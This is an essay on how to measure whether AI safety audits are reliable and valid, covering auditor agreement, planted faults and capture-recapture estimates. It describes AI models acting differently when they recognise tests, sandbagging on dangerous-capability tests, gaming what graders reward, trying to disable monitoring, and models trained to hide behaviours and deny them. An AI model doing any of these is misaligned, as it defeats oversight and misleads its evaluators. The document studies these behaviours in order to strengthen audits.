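Nursing home managers bring in extra staff when inspectors arrive, but an AI model can change its behaviour without its developer doing anything, because something in its instructions looks like a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Apollo Research reported in November 2026 that its joint work with OpenAI had shown that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. The collaboration also found that models can increasingly favour what a grader seems to reward over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning continues. Such a model may well treat an auditor as another grader.

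A surprise visit doesn't solve this problem, because the test itself gives the auditor away. Suppose a model misbehaves in a certain share of real tasks, recognises some tests, and always behaves well when it does. Then

measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

| Model | True rate of misbehaviour | Tests recognised | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 90% | 0.2% |
| B | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

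Model A is twice as dangerous as model B but looks less than half as dangerous. In nursing homes, the temporary improvements were mostly too small to change the ranking. With AI models, they could reverse it, since a more capable model may be both more dangerous and better at recognizing tests. Two auditors using the same tests would also agree closely on the wrong figure for each model.

A related problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities to avoid triggering a safety threshold. An auditor who sees only the model's answers can't easily tell this from a real lack of ability.

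Inside access helps because auditors can look at records of what the model did when nobody was testing it. Apollo Research plans to check whether models have tried to subvert their controls during OpenAI's internal use, and whether tests can provoke them to do so. This resembles using hospital bills to find nursing home falls. Auditors can also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which sometimes includes a suspicion that it is being tested. But this reasoning may leave out what matters, and Apollo Research has set out to learn whether it would reveal an attempt at subversion. At AAL-2 and above, auditors would also examine the model's internal workings.

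Auditors also have to keep their tests away from the developer. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's tests without consent. They suggest planting distinctive data in the tests so that auditors can find out later whether a model was trained on the tests.

This makes it harder to check whether auditors agree. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. A second auditor does need to be able to run the same test, but each repetition increases the risk that the test will leak into training data. Auditors could keep a large private stock of equivalent tests and draw a different sample each time, if they first show that the samples are equally difficult and equally hard to recognise.

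## How to measure the reliability and validity of an AI audit

Researchers could begin to measure the reliability of AI audits now, because much of the evidence behind the public scorecards is published and can be scored again without a company's permission. They would need some developers to cooperate to find out how many problems auditors miss. Testing whether good scores go with less harm will take years, and there may never be enough developers for a precise answer. It makes sense to work in that order. The numbers below are illustrative unless a source is cited.

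### Ten auditors, twelve developers, no discussion

The researchers assemble an evidence file for each of twelve developers, containing its safety framework, model documentation and published test results. They freeze the files on a set date so that changes at the companies can't cause disagreement among the auditors. Ten auditors then score all twelve developers against the same checklist, without seeing or discussing each other's scores.

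Before scoring starts, the researchers publish the checklist and their planned analysis. Brundage and colleagues recommend this step, called pre-registration, for audits in general because it stops people from choosing a method after seeing which one gives a convenient result.

Auditors have to start from a blank form because checking someone else's verdict is a different and easier task. *VADE* (2026) reports a test of this with analyses in finance and law. A second worker had derived each answer from the evidence without seeing the first worker's analysis, and comparing the two had exposed 133 defects. An inspector who received the first analysis along with the evidence found 57% of those defects and missed 32% entirely. Fixing most of the missed defects required changing the main conclusion. The test is biased against the inspector because it covers only defects that independent work had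 already found, but 32% is still a high miss rate for someone who had the evidence.

The researchers also need to keep every auditor's individual scores. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes how a panel at a global bank scored ten platforms for building AI agents. The organisers kept only the averages, so nobody can calculate how closely the panel members agreed.

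Every auditor should score every developer. Normally each developer has its own auditor, so a low score could mean a weak developer or a strict auditor.

### Splitting the variation in scores

With all 120 scores in hand, the researchers can work out where the differences come from. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains the standard method, generalisability theory, which treats each score as a sum:

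score = overall average + developer's quality + auditor's leniency or strictness + remainder

Suppose one auditor's scores for the twelve developers average 6 points below the panel's because the auditor is stricter. If the same auditor scores one developer 15 points below the panel's score, strictness accounts for 6 of those points and the remainder is 9. The remainder includes careless mistakes as well as real disagreements about what that company's evidence means.

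The method estimates a variance for each part. Suppose the results are 60 for developers, 20 for strictness and 40 for the remainder. If *n* auditors score each developer and the researchers average their scores, then

reliability for ranking = 60 / (60 + 40/n)

reliability for a pass mark = 60 / (60 + (20 + 40)/n)

These correspond to the consistency and absolute-agreement versions of the ICC, so strictness counts as error only in the second.

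| Auditors per developer | Reliability for ranking | Reliability for a pass mark | Chance that a developer with a true score of 75 fails a pass mark of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 26% |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 13% |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 7% |

The last column assumes that errors follow a bell curve. With one auditor, the error variance is 60, so a score is typically wrong by about 7.7 points, and errors of more than 5 points in the wrong direction are common. A developer that deserves a 65 has the same 26% chance of passing by mistake. The "true score" is only the average that a very large group of similar auditors would give, and they could all be wrong about how safe the developer is.

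How reliable a score should be depends on its use. Ankomah, Annan-Brew and colleagues (2026), in *Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory*, cite a recommendation of at least 0.8 for scores used as feedback and 0.9 for scores that decide an outcome. They apply the method to the grades that supervisors gave trainee teachers in Ghana on a 20-item form, and report 0.90. In the example above, a pass mark would need four auditors per developer to reach 0.8 and nine to reach 0.9, which is probably more than any regulator would pay for.

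A cheaper option is to correct for each auditor's strictness. Once ten auditors have scored the same twelve files, each auditor's strictness is known to within about 2 points. Adjusting an auditor's later scores for strictness would raise their reliability for deciding who meets a pass mark from 0.50 to about 0.58, if the auditor stays equally strict. The shared files would also allow comparison with other auditors when an auditor has only two clients.

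Legal experts who assess AI systems seem to differ in strictness. In *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), six of them rated fictional documents describing AI systems for compliance with the EU's AI Act, with three experts per document. On a scale from 1 to 5, one expert tended to score about 0.9 points too low and another about 0.6 too high. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.65 for all six experts and 0.79 without those two. Dropping the most extreme raters nearly always raises agreement, so this increase probably overstates the effect of strictness, and the researchers rightly kept all six in their analysis.

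### Why three auditors are too few for the study

Three auditors may be enough to produce a decent average, but not to measure how much auditors differ. Ten would give a rough but usable estimate. If the estimated variance in strictness were 20, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8 to 75 with ten auditors and from about 3 to over 900 with three. Kishore finds a similar problem in simulated data, where the interval for differences in severity between three AI raters runs from 0.02 to 4.1 around an estimate of 0.08.

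Asking one auditor to repeat the work doesn't solve this. In the same simulation, an AI model that rated the same texts five times with the same instructions gave nearly identical ratings, with an alpha between 0.91 and 0.94. But the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 once differences between models and between wordings of the instructions counted as error. Kishore invented the data to teach the method, so the figures show that such a gap is possible but not how common it is. An audit firm whose staff re-mark each other's files could similarly overestimate its reliability, because they all learned the firm's way of reading the checklist.

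### Items, repeat scoring and the pass mark

A total score can be reliable even when individual items are not, as in the Kansas nursing homes, so the researchers should also calculate agreement for each item. Caban advises using Cohen's kappa only when the same two raters score everything, and Krippendorff's alpha for larger panels with graded scores. Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.80 for scores that decide compliance and 0.70 for other safety scores. These thresholds are conventions, and nobody has shown that audits that meet them prevent more harm.

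Twelve developers are too few to estimate alpha precisely for any single item. The researchers could instead pool similar items and compare, for example, factual questions with questions of judgement, or critical items with minor ones. A comparison of this kind led King County to base its restaurant ratings on critical violations alone. If AI auditors were least consistent on the critical items, a developer's total score would be hard to defend.

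Auditors may also let their general impression of a company influence their scores on every item, which psychologists call a halo effect. At the bank, platforms that scored well on one capability scored well on nearly all the others. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely scores on different items rise and fall together, was 0.98 across nine capabilities as different as memory and ease of use. Ali and colleagues conclude that the panel was largely rating how impressive each vendor's demonstration was. An alpha of 0.98 is suspiciously high, although some platforms may be better at everything. Auditors can reduce the risk of a halo effect by scoring one item for all twelve developers before moving on to the next.

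About two months later, when the auditors have forgotten most of their answers, they score the same files again. This second round can also test for bunching. The researchers tell five randomly chosen auditors that 70 is the pass mark and that the results will appear as passes and fails. They don't mention a pass mark to the other five, so any change in those auditors' scores measures how consistent each auditor is. If the first five give noticeably more scores just above 70, the pass mark is distorting their judgement. With 60 scores in each group, the researchers would have a fair chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 30% in the share of scores between 70 and 72, but would probably miss a smaller one. Real auditors have clients to lose, so the true effect could be larger than this test suggests.

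None of this measures disagreement between auditors about what to examine. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people work with AI, notes that a person's score on a practical test depends heavily on which tasks they get. An inside audit's result may also depend on which engineers the auditors interview and which models they test. To measure this, two teams would have to audit the same company, each choosing its own interviewees and models. Their scores would probably agree less than those of two teams given identical files, but their level of agreement would better show how far a real audit can be trusted.

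### Planting faults

Ten auditors can agree closely and still all miss the same problem. The most direct test for this is to hide known faults in the evidence and count how many the auditors find.

With a developer's consent, researchers can test whether auditors notice faults by planting a few in a copy of its internal records. For example, they might change a log to show that a required test never ran on the final version of a model, or change the minutes of a meeting to show that managers approved a release the day after it happened. The researchers should never alter the company's working records, because an employee could act on a false entry. A third party holds the sealed list of changes. The auditors agree in advance that some files may contain planted faults, without knowing which.

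If an auditor finds 14 of 20 planted faults, the find rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 85%. Narrowing the interval to about 10 points either way would take about 80 faults. Ten auditors searching for the same 20 faults would produce 200 results, which would help compare the auditors, but the average find rate would still depend on whether those 20 faults happened to be easy to find.

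Artificial faults may well be easier to find than real ones. Software engineers tried planting faults decades ago, and Briand, El Emam and colleagues report the objection that it is hard to invent faults that resemble natural ones (*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*). The developer's own history is a better source of faults. If a company once discovered that its monitoring had missed a group of internal users, the researchers could put that fault back into the file as it was before anyone noticed.

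AI researchers have already planted faults in models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or favouring a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator then questioned each model. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. With that tool, the rate reached 86.6% for one group of models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. Models that had learned from examples of the behaviour were harder to catch. A find rate therefore means little unless the planted faults resemble those an auditor would meet in practice. The researchers should plant several kinds of fault and report the find rate for each.

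The investigator in *AuditBench* could also make ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right. An auditor who reports everything as suspicious would do well by that standard, so the study also needs to count false alarms. Since a real file may contain faults that nobody planted, a separate group of experts has to check each unexpected finding before calling it false.

The closest precedent for planting faults in documents is *AIReg-Bench*. Marino and colleagues had an AI model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation and steered two-thirds of them towards a breach of the AI Act. Experts gave the excerpts a median plausibility rating of 4 out of 5, so realistic files seem feasible. However, Marino and colleagues treated the experts' verdicts as the correct answers and used them to test AI models. They do not report how many of the intended breaches the experts noticed, which is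 the figure an audit study would need.

Researchers should plant only a few faults in each file. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested how well AI models find security flaws in computer code. One model found 91% of the flaws in C files with one flaw each, but only 39% in files with nine. Human auditors' detection rates may not fall in the same way, but a file with nine faults would be unrealistic and would make them suspect a test.

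The researchers can also test whether auditors' scores change with something that should not affect them, such as the length of a document. Kishore built a preference for longer answers into the simulated AI raters, and none of the usual checks on reliability and agreement revealed it. Auditors could also favor longer safety frameworks. The researchers could give half the auditors a framework and the other half the same framework with twenty extra pages that add no commitments. If the longer version scores higher, the auditors are rewarding length.

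### Estimating the problems nobody found

Not every developer will agree to planted faults, but researchers can also estimate the number of missed problems from the overlap between two auditors' findings. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals.

Suppose auditor A finds 12 problems, auditor B finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. B found half of the problems that A found. If B also found half of all the problems, there must be about 20:

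estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the auditors found 16 different problems, so an estimated 4 remain undetected. With such small numbers, uncertainty from chance alone gives a range of about 16 to 25 for the total.

The calculation assumes that B is as likely to find a problem A missed as one A found. This is rarely true, because some problems are obvious to everyone and others are invisible to anyone with the same training. Suppose the developer really has 30 problems, and neither auditor has learned to look for 10 of them. Among the other 20, A finds 12, B finds 10 and they share 6. The formula still gives 20, which leaves out the 10 problems that neither auditor looked for.

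Briand and colleagues tested the method using data from software professionals at a NASA centre, who had inspected documents with known defects. The estimates were usually too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough to use with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best versions had typical errors of 5% to 16%. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults. They proposed a correction based on experience from earlier inspections, which AI auditing does not yet have.

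Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they use two sets of records to estimate the number of cases of a disease. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the estimate is too low when a case in one source is more likely to be in the other, and too high when it is less likely to be. Estimates from AI audits could also be too high. OpenAI gave each of its four outside assessors a different subject, so they would share few findings even if they missed nothing, and the formula would suggest a huge number of undiscovered problems. Overlap estimates make sense only for auditors who were looking for the same things.

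Readers can't tell from the result alone that the assumption has failed. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used overlapping logs to estimate how many actions by AI agents were unrecorded. When records went missing at random, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time. When logs lost a fifth more of the actions that another record also couldn't show, the intervals were hardly any wider but contained the true number only 19% of the time.

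Someone also has to decide which findings describe the same problem. If one auditor writes that a test was late and another writes that a manager approved a release without the results, they may have found one problem or two. The estimate is 20 if the auditors share 6 findings, 24 if they share 5, and 15 if they share 8. Two people should match the findings separately, without knowing how their decisions affect the estimate.

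For these reasons, auditors of the same subject should present the estimate as a likely minimum. Planted faults can show how far it falls short. If the overlap method estimates 15 planted faults when there are 20, its estimate of the real faults is probably also too low.

### Too few developers for a test against harm

Even if auditors are consistent and miss little, the checklist may cover the wrong things, so researchers also need to check whether developers with better scores later cause less harm.

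A study of twelve developers would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation were about 0.73 or stronger. Very few inspection scores predict harm that well. Detecting a correlation of 0.32, like the one between nursing home inspections and mortality, would take about 75 developers, several times the number of frontier developers.

Errors in measurement make this worse. In the usual model,

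observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the outcome)

Suppose the true correlation between safety practices and harm is 0.50. With perfect measurement, a study would need about 30 developers to detect it. But suppose the record of harm has a reliability of only 0.50, because many incidents never become public. If three auditors score each developer, with a reliability of 0.82, the expected correlation falls to 0.32 and the study needs about 75 developers. If one auditor scores all of them, it falls to 0.27 and the study needs about 100. A weak correlation could therefore result from inconsistent scoring by auditors, even if the checklist is good.

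Waiting for disasters would not help either. If twelve developers went three years without one, the data would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a risk of about 8% a year for each developer, or nearly one disaster a year among the twelve. And because every developer would have the same clean record, the data would not show whether high scorers are safer than low scorers.

### What to count instead of disasters

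Researchers can compare audit results with outcomes that are more common than disasters and plausibly related to them. The main candidates are near misses, problems discovered later, and whether companies keep their commitments.

A near miss might be an attacker who gets past a safeguard but is caught before doing damage, or a model that tries to disable its monitoring and fails. These events are close to the harm audits are meant to prevent, but a company that monitors carefully will detect more of them. If one developer has 40 near misses and detects 90%, it will report 36. If another has 60 and detects 30%, it will report 18 and look twice as safe. Near misses found by outsiders, such as security researchers who test every company in the same way, are therefore more useful than those the companies report. California's state office could also compare incident reports with audit scores,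 because it knows which company filed each report.

Later disclosures allow a more direct test of the auditors. When a lawsuit, a whistleblower or the company itself reveals a problem that existed on the day of an audit, researchers can check whether the auditor reported it. They should count only problems that were within the audit's scope and visible in the evidence at the time, as federal inspectors do when they review state inspections of nursing homes. Whoever decides which problems qualify should not know what the auditor concluded, because problems seem easier to spot in hindsight. Disclosures are also biased toward the largest companies, which get the most attention from journalists and litigants.

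Kept commitments are the easiest outcome to measure. A developer either published its promised risk assessment on time or didn't, and a study could check hundreds of such promises within a year. Twelve developers with 20 commitments each would give 240 results. These wouldn't be independent, because a careless company breaks many promises, but if results from the same company had a correlation of 0.1, the 240 would provide about as much information as 80 independent ones. However, a company can do well on this measure by promising very little. Researchers could avoid this problem by checking every company against the same list of common practices, such as releasing test results on the day a model becomes available. Even then, they would be measuring a company's reliability, which may differ from its safety.

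Later disclosures seem the best of these measures, because they concern real problems that an auditor had a chance to find. Near misses found by outsiders come next. Kept commitments can give an early indication while the other evidence accumulates. Agreement among all three would be reassuring but not conclusive, because public scrutiny affects all of them and could make the best-known companies look worst on every measure.

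Whatever outcomes the researchers choose, they should define them before the audits begin and have them recorded by people who don't know the scores. Independent observers who play no part in the scoring, like those King County sent into restaurants, would be ideal if companies let them in.

### Cost, confidentiality and the small pool of auditors

Scoring published evidence would be fairly cheap. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that assessing one high-risk AI system under the AI Act takes up to two and a half days and costs €7,500. If scoring a developer's file takes as long and costs as much, ten auditors could each score the same twelve developers in a combined 300 working days, for about €900,000. By comparison, Apollo Research's team of six will spend a combined 500 or so working days at OpenAI over four months.

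Repeating whole inside audits would be much more expensive, since three teams of that size at each of six developers would need 36 years of work in total. A second team could instead repeat a randomly chosen part of each audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a future oversight body inspect auditors this way, with a separate auditor given the same access to redo the work. They also want funders to pay for regular public reports on audit quality, including whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

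Confidentiality is less of an obstacle to measuring agreement than to publishing an audit. Researchers need only the auditors' scores, so a company could keep the underlying documents confidential and still release a table showing how often two teams agreed. More than 100 people have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks companies to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them explain how their conclusions differ. A company would find it hard to justify refusing even this on security grounds.

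The auditors may be more reluctant. An auditing firm has little to gain from a published find rate of 40%, and regulators have avoided such studies for similar reasons. In the first round, researchers could identify auditors only by code and give each its own results privately. Auditors may also fear lawsuits from companies that dispute a bad score. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith. Until a law provides that protection, the study's contracts would have to.

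Finding ten independent auditors could be the hardest part. METR assesses Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and is in talks with Hugging Face. People from so few organisations will have read the same papers and often each other's reports, so they may agree more than strangers would. *AIReg-Bench* had to recruit law students because so few experts on the AI Act had the time. Academics with some training in auditing would be a larger source of auditors, and comparing them with professionals would show whether experience improves the find rate.

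Researchers could make up for the shortage of real developers in part of the study by writing files on fictional ones. They can write as many as they need, and a fictional company has no reputation to influence auditors. These files would help measure how strict auditors are and how often they miss faults, but not whether scores predict harm. Researchers would also need real files to estimate the variance between developers, because fictional companies might differ from each other more or less than real ones do.

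The researchers should run a small pilot before paying for the full study. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends using a pilot to find out where most of the variation lies before choosing the full design. Four auditors could each score four of the frameworks that SaferAI has already rated, which would take about 40 working days. If they disagreed mostly because some were stricter than others, the full study would need more auditors. If they disagreed mostly about what the criteria meant, the researchers should rewrite the checklist first.
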